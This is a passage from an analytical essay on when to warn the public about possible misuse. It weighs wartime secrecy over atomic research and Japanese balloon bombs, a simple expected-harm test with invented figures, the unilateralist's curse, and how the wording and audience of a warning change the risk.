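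The American scientists were probably still right to stop publishing. Flyorov learned that foreigners thought a bomb worth attempting, but he didn't learn their results. He could interpret the silence only because he already knew the field. A few specialists can infer from a gap in the journals that an idea they have already had is promising, whereas a public warning can reach people who have never had the idea.

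### The editor and the censors

In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* published "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill in which an agent of the "Seilla" goes behind the lines of the "Sixa" to destroy their atomic bomb. According to Flying Cars and Food Pills, the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, had suggested the plot and taught Cartmill the physics by letter. Military intelligence wanted to know whether somebody had leaked the secrets of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. Boing Boing's *Science fiction writers implicated in vast A-bomb conspiracy, 1944* (2008) quotes the novelist Robert Silverberg, who says the investigators became more suspicious when they learned that Cartmill lived in Manhattan Beach, California.

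The fan magazine Scientifictionist (1946) reported that Campbell convinced the army that suppressing atomic stories "would be a deadly tip-off to the enemy". The argument is clever, because regular readers might well have noticed if such stories stopped. But the evidence that it persuaded anyone is poor. The magazine's account appeared two years after the events and flatters Campbell, while Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says the investigators found nothing compromising but told Campbell to stop talking about atomic bombs.

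Another doubtful part of the legend is that Cartmill used only material from public libraries. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cartmill, Cleve* says Campbell truthfully assured the investigators of this. But according to a passage about the investigation quoted by the Lyncean Group, Cartmill explained that he took most of the technical material from Campbell's letters. Campbell may have found it in a library himself, though he had also spent half a day with nuclear researchers at Columbia University in 1940, according to a letter that a reader quotes beneath Wellerstein's article.

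Much better evidence shows that the government's censors reasoned as Campbell is supposed to have. The Office of Censorship relied on newspapers and broadcasters to withhold military secrets voluntarily, and Sweeney's account draws on its files. When the armed forces banned all news of radar, journalists concluded that anything the military tried so hard to hide must be newsworthy. The army later asked for a complete blackout on its atomic plants in Tennessee and Washington State. Nathaniel Howard, who ran the office's press division, replied that nobody could hide building sites with thousands of workers, and he feared that an attempt would make reporters curious.

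Instead, on 28 June 1943, the office sent editors and broadcasters a confidential note asking them not to mention atomic research. General George Strong, the head of army intelligence, suggested disguising the importance of uranium by listing it among harmless elements, much as the government in the spy example hid worthless subjects along with valuable ones. The disguise was only partial, because the same note named atomic energy. The Associated Press asked what the note was meant to hide. The trade magazine *Editor & Publisher* later recalled that science writers' discussion of the subject "stopped immediately", which left another silence that someone like Flyorov could notice.

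The censors did better in July 1945, when the army tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico and announced that an ammunition dump had exploded. Two of the project's security officers wanted to suppress interviews with people who had seen the flash. The censors replied that suppressing news of an apparently routine explosion would attract attention, and they let the interviews run. New Mexico newspapers printed them, but East Coast papers ignored them.

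### Balloons over the American West

Between November 1944 and April 1945, Japan released about 9,300 hydrogen balloons into winds blowing towards North America. Most carried small bombs meant to start forest fires and spread panic. The Canadian Army Headquarters Historical Section's *The Japanese Balloon Enterprise Against North America* (1949) explains the campaign as retaliation for an American air raid in 1942. Perhaps a tenth of the balloons crossed the ocean, and people had found about 300 by the end of the war.

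Americans had already read about the balloons when the silence began. Two timber cutters found one near Kalispell, Montana, in December 1944, and newspapers nationwide ran the story after the censors cleared it. *Newsweek* suggested that the balloon had carried passengers. According to HistoryNet, a reporter asked President Roosevelt on 2 January 1945 whether the balloons might be part of a "spy offensive", and he said he knew no more than the press did.

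Two days later the Office of Censorship asked newspapers and radio stations to report nothing about the balloons, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts. Officials wanted to avoid panic and to keep Japan from learning where and when the balloons were landing, which might have helped it launch them more effectively. In Portland the censorship itself briefly became news, and Southern Oregon History reproduces a headline saying that it "Has Newspaper Men Wondering".

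People who found balloons didn't know how dangerous they were. The historian Ross Coen told TIME that townspeople carried them into town and stuffed them into the trunks of their cars. In Alberta some boys took a red-hot poker to a container of explosive. A Canadian colonel cited the boys in February when he argued for discreet publicity. The police agreed, because ranchers and trappers wouldn't report what they found unless they knew somebody wanted to hear about it. By 23 March Canada had decided, without announcing it, to let soldiers and police in its four western provinces warn people by word of mouth, while newspapers and radio stayed silent. American censors made a smaller concession that month, letting newspapers report damage and casualties from the balloons if they didn't indicate the cause.

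On 5 May, Archie Mitchell, a minister, drove his pregnant wife, Elsie, and five children from his Sunday school to a picnic near Bly, Oregon. While he was parking the car, she called out that they had found what looked like a balloon. According to TIME, he knew about the balloon bombs, but she and the children did not. Before he could warn them, a bomb exploded, killing her and the children. The six were the only people killed by enemy action on the United States mainland during the war. Oregon newspapers reported an explosion "of unknown origin".

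The army then began warning people by word of mouth, without consulting the censors. It arranged for schools and civic clubs west of the Mississippi to hear a short statement telling children not to pick up strange objects. The message changed as the children repeated it. In St Paul, Minnesota, a three-year-old came home saying that red balloons would blow up and kill her and her mother, and when a car backfired she ran indoors screaming. Callers told the city's newspaper that parts of San Francisco had been wiped out and that people had died in western Minnesota. Its editor, Russ Wiggins, warned the director of censorship, Byron Price, that the rumours would continue until newspapers could print the facts.

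Price told the army that he would expose its campaign unless it made a public statement. An admiral objected that a statement would "kill Americans", but his superior overruled him, and the army and navy issued one on 22 May. Canada released a warning the same day. Both governments asked journalists to keep withholding the number of balloons and where they had landed. American newspapers had to wait about another week to connect the warning with the deaths in Oregon.

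### Six deaths against an uncertain gain

The blackout did keep useful information from Japan. The Japanese could track the few balloons that carried radio equipment for only about 1,200 miles, so American newspapers would have been an obvious way to find out where the others had gone. Sweeney thinks the silence kept Japan spending money for six months on a nearly useless weapon. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Balloon Bombs* says instead that Japan halted the launches because it was discouraged by their apparent failure. These would be opposite benefits, one from prolonging the campaign and the other from shortening it. Japan may have wasted money for some months and then lost heart, but WW2 Days' *Japanese Balloon Bombs Over U.S. West Coast* adds that the winds had weakened and Japan was running out of hydrogen, so the launches might well have stopped in April even without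 the blackout. The Canadian historians also report that the Japanese went on studying winds over the Pacific almost until the end of the war, which suggests that they hadn't given up the idea.

The harm from silence is clearer, though a warning might not have saved the people at Bly. Mitchell's knowledge of the danger didn't help because he was out of reach when the others found the balloon. With a public warning, all of them could have known, and children who have heard that balloons explode are less likely to touch one. A navy expert judged from the mildew and rust that the balloon had been lying there for some time. Japan had made its last launches on 20 April, so by the day of the picnic the silence was guarding against a campaign that had ended, and it left the public exposed to bombs already on the ground. American officials didn't know that the launches had stopped, but they knew that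 unexploded bombs lay in the woods.

Officials could have warned people about the bombs and still concealed the results, as the statement of 22 May did. The press had already done something similar with German rockets. Londoners obviously knew about the rockets, but newspapers withheld where they landed, which Sweeney says kept Germany from learning how effective they were. Japan knew it was sending balloons, and American magazines had already revealed that some had arrived. In early January officials had only just worked out what the balloons were and feared that some might carry germs, so a short delay was reasonable. But by late March, when Canada was letting officials warn people, it is hard to see what a similar American warning would have given away.

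This case is evidence that silence can harm the people it leaves uninformed. It is not evidence about whether silence stops attackers from getting an idea, because Japan already had the idea and was acting on it, and the American censors were hiding the results of its attacks.

### When silence works

The balloons were hard to keep secret because they drifted over half a continent, where miners and schoolchildren could see them. People who see something strange will talk about it whether or not newspapers do, and if officials stay silent, nobody corrects the rumours.

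Silence also draws less attention when it doesn't interrupt a visible pattern. An outsider can't tell whether scientists who have never published on a subject are keeping quiet or are just ignorant of it or uninterested, but if they have published every month and then stop, he has reason to wonder why. The censors avoided this problem by letting ordinary stories about an explosion run in New Mexico, which they could do only because the army had told a lie that the stories seemed to fit.

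Silence is much easier to justify when someone can protect the people at risk without telling them. In coordinated disclosure, for example, a software maker can prepare a patch before it announces the flaw. Nobody could protect the picnickers at Bly this way, because soldiers couldn't search every forest in the West for balloon bombs. The only practical protection was for people to know not to touch them.

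Never raising a subject is different from withdrawing one that is already public. An engineer who has told nobody that swindlers could use voice cloning can keep quiet without anyone noticing. If she gives an interview about it and then persuades the newspaper to delete it, some readers will remember the interview, others will have copies, and anyone who notices the deletion will wonder why. In a wartime example from Sweeney, the *Saturday Evening Post* published an article on atomic energy by the science reporter William Laurence in 1940, and army officers later asked libraries nationwide to take the issue off their shelves. This kept the article from some library users, but librarians across the country learned which issue worried the army.

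Withdrawing published material makes more sense when it contains details that an attacker would need to look up. Removing a blueprint can keep him from getting it even if he learns that it once existed. If the material contained only an idea, an attacker who has read it already has all of it, and he can infer from its removal that somebody thinks the idea would work.

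## Weighing whether to warn

To decide whether to warn, a speaker has to compare the harm a warning might do by giving attackers an idea with the harm silence might do by leaving people unprotected, as it left the picnickers at Bly. Both have to be measured on the same scale. The simplest is expected harm over a fixed period, such as the number of deaths expected in the next ten years.

### A test with three numbers

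Let B be the baseline harm, meaning the harm expected from the misuse if nobody issues the warning. Let D be the harm that the extra attention adds, before any new defences reduce it. Let r be the share of B + D that defences prompted by the warning prevent. Defences that people would have built anyway don't count towards r, because B already accounts for them.

Silence costs B. A warning raises the harm to B + D, and the new defences then remove a share r of it, so warning costs (B + D)(1 − r). The warning is better when

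(B + D)(1 − r) < B.

As long as B + D is more than zero, dividing both sides by it gives 1 − r < B/(B + D), which is the same as

r > D/(B + D).

In words, the defences have to prevent more harm than the attention adds.

The figures in this example are invented. Attackers attempt some attack twice each decade. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and a success kills 1,000 people, so B is 2 × 0.05 × 1,000, or 100 deaths. If a warning prompts one more such attempt, D is 50, and r must exceed 50/150, or one third, for the warning to reduce deaths. If defences prevent exactly a third of the 150 deaths, 100 remain, the same number as without a warning.

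| Invented case | B | D | What the defences must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extra attempt | 100 | 50 | Prevent more than 33% of the harm |
| The same, but defences are absent for the first 40% of the decade | 100 | 50 | Prevent more than about 56% of the harm once they are in place |
| The extra attacker would otherwise have used a method expected to kill 20 | 100 | 30 | Prevent more than about 23% |
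| The same attacker, but attempts succeed only 1% of the time | 20 | −10 | Nothing |

In the second case the harm falls evenly over the decade, so the defences can act on only 60% of it. To prevent a third of the total, they must stop about 56% of the harm that occurs after they arrive. That figure is too low if attackers respond to a warning quickly, as people who exploit software flaws do. If the extra attempt always comes before the defences arrive, the defences must prevent 50 of the 60 baseline deaths expected later, or 83%.

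In the third and fourth cases, the extra attacker gives up an old method that would have caused 20 expected deaths. In the third, the new method adds 50, so D is 30. In the fourth, the new method works only 1% of the time and adds 10, so D is −10. In that case the attention reduces the harm, and the warning is worth giving even if nobody acts on it, provided that he does abandon the old method.

In the first case, the threshold would be one third whether a successful attack killed ten people or a million, because the number of deaths multiplies both B and D. The threshold depends on how many attempts the warning adds compared with how many there would have been anyway. Suppose swindlers would clone voices 1,000 times next year, and the engineer's interview prompts 50 more attempts. Her interview is worthwhile if it leads families and phone companies to prevent 5% of the 1,050 frauds. If a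 weapon would normally attract one attempt in a century, and a minister's speech adds one this decade, the defences would have to prevent about 91% of the decade's expected harm. Warnings about a misuse that attackers have overlooked are therefore the hardest to justify, although defenders may have overlooked it too and so have more to learn.

The test leaves out some things a speaker may care about, such as the price of the defences, public fear and the cost of responding to hoaxes. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise set aside the wider benefits of open science, including economic growth and outsiders' ability to see what laboratories are doing. They say that security should be only one consideration in deciding whether to publish.

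### Estimating the inputs

Shevlane and Dafoe list the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. They had scientific papers in mind, but most of the factors also apply to warnings and affect B, D or r.

| Question | Effect on the test |
|---|---|
| Would attackers discover the idea themselves or learn it from each other? | If so, B is larger and D is smaller |
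| Will attackers notice the publication, understand it and believe it? | If not, D is smaller |
| Does it contain all they need, or must they supply money and skill? | The more they must supply, the smaller D is |
| Can attackers turn knowledge meant for defence to their own use? | If so, D is larger and r is smaller |
| Did defenders already know, and can they use what they learn? | If they knew or can't use it, r is smaller |
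| How many more people will look for a solution, and does a good one exist? | More people and a better solution make r larger |
| Can one organisation apply the solution, or must millions of people adopt it? | Central control usually makes r larger |

Publishing a defence against misuse can weaken it. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly so that people could learn to detect such articles. When the team used its detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect. A forger with the detector could filter articles in the same way.

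Researchers sometimes weigh such questions informally. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate AI search engines, gives three reasons for publishing its measurements: companies already sell this kind of manipulation, defenders need the measurements more than manipulators do, and without them nobody could judge how serious the problem is. The first is an argument that D is small compared with B, and the other two are arguments that r is large. These reasons are plausible, but the researchers were judging their own paper and gave no estimate of how many new manipulators it might attract.

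When the misuse is common, as fraud is, B is the easiest input to estimate because police and companies count cases. For rare attacks, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes three sources of data: experiments, records of past incidents and expert judgement. Each has problems. Records often show that an attack happened but not which tools the attacker used, and experts need some data before they can make an informed guess.

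The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the risk of people causing an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 in 2028 at 0.3%, which implies at least 300 expected deaths. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a certain difficult laboratory task. With the same AI capability, it was only 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to get round safeguards and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

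Those defences would cut the risk by 68%. Cancelling the whole increase from 0.3% to 1.25% would take a cut of 76%, so the experts thought the defences would fall slightly short. We can't use this increase to estimate D for a warning, because it came from AI's abilities and not from attention. We can't use 68% as r either, because a warning would only change the chance of getting the defences. If it raised that chance by 20 percentage points, an invented figure, r would be only about 14%.

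Expert estimates can also prove wrong quickly. Most participants thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. The institute later asked people to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether AI helps with laboratory work. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, did better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. The forecasters then moved closer together in their estimates of the risk of an outbreak, but they had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

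### Why D is the least known

The best historical evidence for D is a few sentences by al-Zawahiri, which don't show how many attempts American warnings added. Research on copycat behavior has better data, but on different acts. Celebrity coverage raises suicides by the reported method by 30%. If a warning raised attempts by the same amount, r would have to exceed 23% for the warning to do more good than harm. But there is no good reason to expect weapon-makers to respond to warnings as suicidal people respond to such coverage.

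Experiments don't help much either. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, recommends "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Researchers tell the participants what to attempt, so these studies can show whether a novice would succeed but not whether a headline would make him want to try.

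An organiser could ask forecasters how many attempts they expect with and without a particular warning. *The Singapore Consensus* also lists the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. This would at least show how much they disagree. But the forecasters would first have to learn about the misuse, so an organiser worried about drawing attention to it would have to choose them carefully.

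A speaker should also avoid treating D and r as independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* criticises most current models for assuming that their inputs are independent, and for warnings D and r are clearly linked. A frightening front-page story may persuade a legislature to pay for defences, but it will also reach more attackers than a notice in a trade journal. It would be a mistake to justify the story using the large r of the front page and the small D of the notice.

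### Uncertainty and delay

Lewis and colleagues advise caution when it's unclear how hazardous some information is, because underestimating the hazard usually has worse consequences than overestimating it. They also show that caution can go wrong. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise. With their journal's permission, they withheld its genetic sequence, which made it harder for other laboratories to develop a treatment or check the claim. When other researchers eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less unusual than reported and antitoxin worked against it. More openness could have corrected the estimate of the danger sooner.

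Uncertainty about D is a reason to hesitate before warning, but B may be uncertain too. A speaker who underestimates B will stay silent while more people die than she expected. *The Singapore Consensus* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for new AI risks. Early protection may prove unnecessary, but if people wait for clear evidence, protection may come too late.

The strongest reason to delay a warning is that it can't be taken back, whereas a speaker who stays silent can still warn later. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, suggests moving fast where actions are reversible and slowing down or pausing where they could cause irreversible harm. Suppose that in the invented attack with B at 100, r is 50% and D is equally likely to be 50 or 150. A warning would then either save 25 lives or cause 25 more deaths, so on average it would save no one. If the speaker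 could learn the value of D by waiting a year, she could warn only if it was 50. The delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth, but she would still save about 11 lives on average.

This works only if she can learn something by waiting. A year of laboratory tests might show whether an attack is feasible, but it probably wouldn't show how many people a headline would attract to it. If nothing she could learn would change her decision, waiting only postpones the protection.

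### If someone else will speak anyway

People who publish something dangerous often say that somebody else would soon have published it. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule for a whole field rules out this excuse, but the test shows how strong the excuse is in a single case.

Suppose r is 50% in the first invented example, so that a warning cuts expected deaths from 100 to 75. If there is an 80% chance that someone else will give an equivalent warning at the same time, silence leads to 80 expected deaths, and speaking up prevents 5 expected deaths instead of 25. Now suppose r is only 20%, so that a warning raises expected deaths to 120. With the same 80% chance of another warning, silence leads to 116, and speaking up adds 4 expected deaths instead of 20. In both cases, the likely second warning makes the decision matter less but doesn't change which choice is better, so it doesn't justify giving a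 harmful warning.

If someone else is going to warn anyway, that can change whether a speaker should warn, provided the two warnings would differ. Suppose a tabloid is certain to run a lurid story that would lead to 130 deaths, and a sober announcement beforehand would replace it and lead to 110. The announcement is then better than silence, though it would be worse than silence if there were no tabloid story. A speaker needs good evidence for such a claim, because it is convenient for anyone who already wants to publish.

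### When one outcome outweighs the others

An average can hide a rare outcome that causes most of the expected deaths. Suppose each attempt in the example also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting an epidemic that kills 10 million people. The epidemic adds 10,000 expected deaths per attempt, while the ordinary attack accounts for only 50. Defences that prevent 90% of the ordinary deaths but do nothing about an epidemic would look excellent in most years. But r would be less than half of 1%, far below the threshold, which would still be one third, so the warning would fail the test.

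*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* makes the general point that average performance says little about safety when rare failures cause most of the harm. But nobody can measure a 1-in-1,000 chance of something that has never happened, so the decision whether to warn can depend on a guess about the least likely outcome. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the epidemic adds 100 expected deaths per attempt instead of 10,000, and r rises to 30%, close to the threshold.

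Lewis and colleagues think that disclosure should need a stronger justification when the worst case is a catastrophe. They compare botulinum toxin, which they consider a possible weapon of terror but not a global danger, with a mousepox experiment that Australian researchers published in 2001. An altered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice, and because mousepox is related to smallpox, some experts feared that someone could make a smallpox virus that vaccines wouldn't stop. Others thought the paper was useful because it showed that the world needed drugs against smallpox as well as vaccines.

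A higher death toll multiplies both the benefit and the harm of a warning, so it doesn't by itself justify a higher bar for warning. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise say that higher stakes amplify the effects of disclosure, whether good or bad. But there are other reasons for a higher bar. Few people attempt catastrophic attacks, so one extra attempt is a large proportional increase, and defences against an epidemic are often slow or incomplete. Where good defences are available quickly, a catastrophic danger can be a very strong reason to warn.

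H5N1 bird flu complicates the comparison further. In 2011 two laboratories found ways to make the virus spread between mammals, and a government advisory board recommended against publishing the results. Lewis and colleagues suggest regarding nature as one of the "bad actors". Publication could help someone misuse the virus, but silence could keep scientists from recognising dangerous changes in wild flu. In a case like this, B should consider natural outbreaks as well as misuse, because the same defences could prevent both.

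### Ten people with the same secret

Several people often know about the same danger, and their guesses about D and r will differ. Suppose ten researchers could each publish a warning that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. If N people each have a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

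Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win and overpay. Even if the researchers in the example are honest, unselfish and right on average, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone.

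Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was in this position in 1939. He realised that splitting uranium atoms could produce an enormously powerful explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Other scientists had made similar discoveries, so Britain might well have started a project without him, but each of them faced the same choice, and any one of them could have revealed that a bomb was possible.

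Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the unilateralist's curse explains the decision to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in a laboratory. He imagines that one scientist in 100 would pursue research that ought to be left alone. If 100 scientists each independently had a 1% chance of pursuing it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%.

These figures are too high when people share the same information. If all ten researchers rely on one consultant's report, they may all be right or all wrong together, and the chance that somebody publishes could be as low as 10%. The curse is strongest when the people who know of the misuse can't consult each other, which is also when each is least likely to know how many others there are.

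A similar problem arises when any one person can block a decision. Suppose a company will issue a warning only if ten managers all approve, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a useful warning dangerous. There is a 65% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example of this.

### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who wants to serve the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the unilateralist's curse if everyone did the same. They suggest three ways to do this.

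The most obvious approach is for the people who know about the misuse to share their evidence and reasoning with each other. This may correct a mistaken estimate before anyone acts on it. But they may not know who else knows, and if the idea itself is dangerous, asking around could spread it.

People who can't talk to each other can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. Before publishing, a researcher can imagine that she is the only one of ten people who thinks it wise, in which case her estimate of the benefit is probably too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much she should adjust in a simple model where the true values of possible actions vary around zero and people's errors are about as large as that variation. If she is the only person who could act, she should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should go ahead only if her estimate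 exceeds 0.54 times the typical error, and with four people the threshold is about equal to the typical error. Few people can do this calculation for a real warning, but it shows that even one or two others with the same secret should make a person considerably more cautious.

The third remedy is to let the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Members can follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote or, when they can't communicate, act only if they think a majority would agree. Even a rule that the tallest member decides would remove the curse, though it would be hard to get the other members to accept it. If the ten researchers vote independently and a warning needs six votes, the chance of wrongly publishing falls from 65% to about 1 in 6,800.

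In 1974 American microbiologists used the third approach when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different sources. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they settled on guidelines. They could coordinate because they were a recognisable group whose members knew each other. Reporters, hobbyists and rival companies who notice the same misuse are much harder to bring together.

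### When the group is wrong

Deferring to a group may suppress a warning people need. Suppose a warning is good, but each of ten researchers has a 60% chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous. If each decides alone, at least one is almost certain to publish it. If they vote independently and publishing requires six votes, there is an 83% chance that they will suppress it. Voting makes matters worse when the researchers share a tendency to be wrong, though it helps when most of them are likely to be right.

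Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked the papers presumably thought it would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. They reply that people may remember acts of defiance that went well better than those that went badly, and that a broader electorate might have approved of Ellsberg's leak. They also argue that if scholars in the past were too deferential, the curse may have been useful then because it pushed against that deference. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so they may need less of a push.

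*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people still face plenty of pressure to conform, including loyalty, lawsuits and lost promotions. It recommends arguing about the specific harm instead of appealing to a general principle that would make people even more deferential. That is good advice for an employee whose company wants to keep quiet about a dangerous product. A comment on the essay adds that many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. The model of the curse assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, so Ellsberg shouldn't have given their silence much weight.

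The choice of voters is therefore as important as the vote. Bostrom and colleagues mention including everyone the decision would affect, not just those able to carry it out. This is impossible for a warning, because asking people whether they want to hear it would reveal it. A few independent people with no stake in the product may be the best substitute. They should include somebody who represents those at risk, since a panel of security specialists may think about attackers and forget what a family could do with the information.

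### Invented precision

A common objection to this approach is that its numbers are made up. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that workshop participants worried that detailed models give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Forecasters can't check a model of an unprecedented catastrophe against past events, as they can with floods. *The Singapore Consensus* adds that insurance methods can miss harms that are hard to express in money or that arise when several risks interact.

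The best reply is to use ranges and see whether the decision changes. If B is 100 and D could be anything from 10 to 100, the threshold is between 9% and 50%. A speaker who is confident that her warning would prevent at least 60% of the harm can go ahead, and one who expects it to prevent at most 5% should keep quiet. If she expects 30%, the test can't settle the question, and a single precise estimate of D would only hide that. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly argues that models can be useful when their estimates of harm differ but they rank the same action best.

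Even a range may mislead if it leaves out how people adapt. The workshop participants pointed out that most risk models describe one attack against one set of defences. Scammers who find that families now call back may learn to intercept the call, so an r of 50% in the first year could fall to 10% by the fifth.

### A duty to tell people at risk

Some people would say that those in danger have a right to know about it, even if warning them leads to more deaths overall. Elsie Mitchell had a strong claim to be told that there might be bombs in the woods where she was taking children, even if keeping this from her saved lives elsewhere. The test leaves out such claims because it measures only how many people come to harm.

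Kembery discusses the related claim that human rights law gives everyone a share in scientific knowledge, and replies that taken literally this would be absurd, since companies routinely keep research confidential. But a right to read a laboratory's research is much weaker than a right to know that one's own life is in danger. The right to know about a danger is strongest when the person can act on the information, as Mitchell could have. In such cases r is usually large as well, so the duty and the test mostly lead to the same decision. They conflict when a warning would help the people who hear it but lead to more deaths among others.

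The test also gives equal weight to deaths that a speaker causes and deaths that she fails to prevent. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it could give the added deaths extra weight. If each added death counts double in the first invented example, and the defences prevent the same share of the old harm and the new, r must exceed one half instead of one third. Someone else might give the added deaths less weight, because the attacker chooses to act on what he hears and bears most of the blame. Neither view is unreasonable, so two people who agree on every estimate may still disagree about whether to warn.

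### Who decides what others may know

A third objection is that experts who run this test decide in private what everyone else may know. They may be protecting their own interests, and the public can't check their reasoning when its subject is secret. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary on the botulinum case that calls it unethical to hinder competing researchers for personal, professional or commercial motives. Kembery criticises a policy that the AI company Conjecture published in 2022, which left decisions to an appointed "infohazard coordinator" without explaining how to classify particular information or holding the coordinator accountable for mistakes. He still thinks more companies should publish such policies, so that outsiders can compare them.

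*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a more detailed process for research that someone wants to withhold. The lead researcher would sit on a committee with an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. They would sign a form that describes who could misuse the work and how much harm might follow, and sets a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. Anyone could appeal, and at least half of the committee hearing the appeal would have to be new to the case.

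This would make it harder to use secrecy as an excuse, but the form covers only the harm that release could do, not the people whom silence would leave unprotected. A committee could therefore fill it in correctly without considering B or r. Adding a line for the harm that withholding could do would fix that.

The proposal's public log is harder to adapt to warnings. Each entry would state that the committee had withheld something and give its category. An entry about a blueprint reveals little, since the details stay secret. But a swindler who read that a committee had withheld a study of voice cloning and telephone fraud would learn most of what the engineer was thinking of telling the newspaper.

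## How wording, audience and timing change the risk

A speaker who fears giving attackers an idea can usually do something between calling a press conference and saying nothing. The engineer who worries about voice cloning could warn only phone companies, wait until they have a remedy, or give her interview without mentioning how little the software costs. Any of these might reduce the harm that attention adds while keeping most of the protection. In the invented attack with a baseline of 100 deaths, cutting the added deaths from 50 to 25 means that defences have to prevent only a fifth of all deaths, instead of a third, to offset the increase.

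These choices affect different steps of an attacker's decision.

| Step | What the speaker can change |
|---|---|
| He hears of the misuse | Audience: whom she tells |
| He believes it would work and be worth the cost | Wording: what she says about ease, price and damage |
| He is able to try it | Timing: whether she speaks before anyone has the ability |
| He expects to get past the defences | Timing and wording: whether a fix exists, and whether she mentions it |
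| He decides whether to do it again | Wording after an attack: what she says about the results |

### Rewriting an alarming sentence

An attacker who hears that a misuse is easy, cheap and devastating has learned most of what he would want to know before attempting it. When William Cohen held up a bag of sugar to show how much anthrax an attack would need, he made the amount look small. Accurate statements about difficulty, past failures and existing defences should make a misuse less appealing, at least to an attacker who believes them.

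Suppose the engineer's first draft says:

> Any crook can now clone your daughter's voice for pennies, and nothing can protect you.

She could replace it with:

> Software can imitate a voice well enough to fool some people over the phone, so if a relative calls asking for money, hang up and call back on a number you already have.

The new version omits "any crook" because it is false. A swindler needs more than the software, though she has no reason to list what else he needs. "For pennies" may be true, but families should call back no matter what the software costs, so printing the price in a newspaper mainly helps swindlers. A phone company deciding how much to spend on protection does need the price, and she can tell the company directly. "Your daughter's" was meant to frighten parents, and it might leave grandparents thinking the warning was for somebody else. "Nothing can protect you"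 was also false, and swindlers could read it as a promise that they would meet no resistance. The new ending gives families a precaution and lets swindlers know that some targets will check.

She has kept the claim that the imitations fool people, because that is the danger. If they fooled most listeners in her tests, she should write "most" instead of "some". Calling the imitations crude might put off a few swindlers, but it would also persuade families that they could recognise a fake. A speaker can leave out a fact that defenders don't need, but she shouldn't deny it or imply the opposite.

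Reassuring facts need the same care. "Most attempts fail" belongs in the warning only if somebody has counted the attempts. If the writer names the banks that have added a second check, swindlers can work out which banks haven't. She could instead tell readers to ask their own bank.

### What happened when newspapers changed their wording

The best evidence about wording comes from guidelines for reporting suicide. In *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism*, Mestas and Arendt (2023) sort the usual advice into four kinds: leave out the method, leave out the place, limit personal details that make readers identify with the person who died, and don't give the story undue prominence. They describe interviews with people who had survived attempts by one method. Nearly all had learned of it from the press, which had implied it was easy, painless and effective. Alarming warnings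 often describe weapons in similar terms.

The most famous test took place in Vienna, where suicides on the underground railway began rising in 1984 while newspapers covered them sensationally. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines and began talking to journalists. According to *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, suicides and attempts on the underground fell from 19 in the first half of that year to 3 in the second. They stayed low in the following years.

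The campaign began after a steep rise, so some fall was likely anyway, but that doesn't easily explain why the numbers stayed down. People may also have switched to other methods, but a later nationwide analysis estimated 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 149. The fall was clearest where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers.

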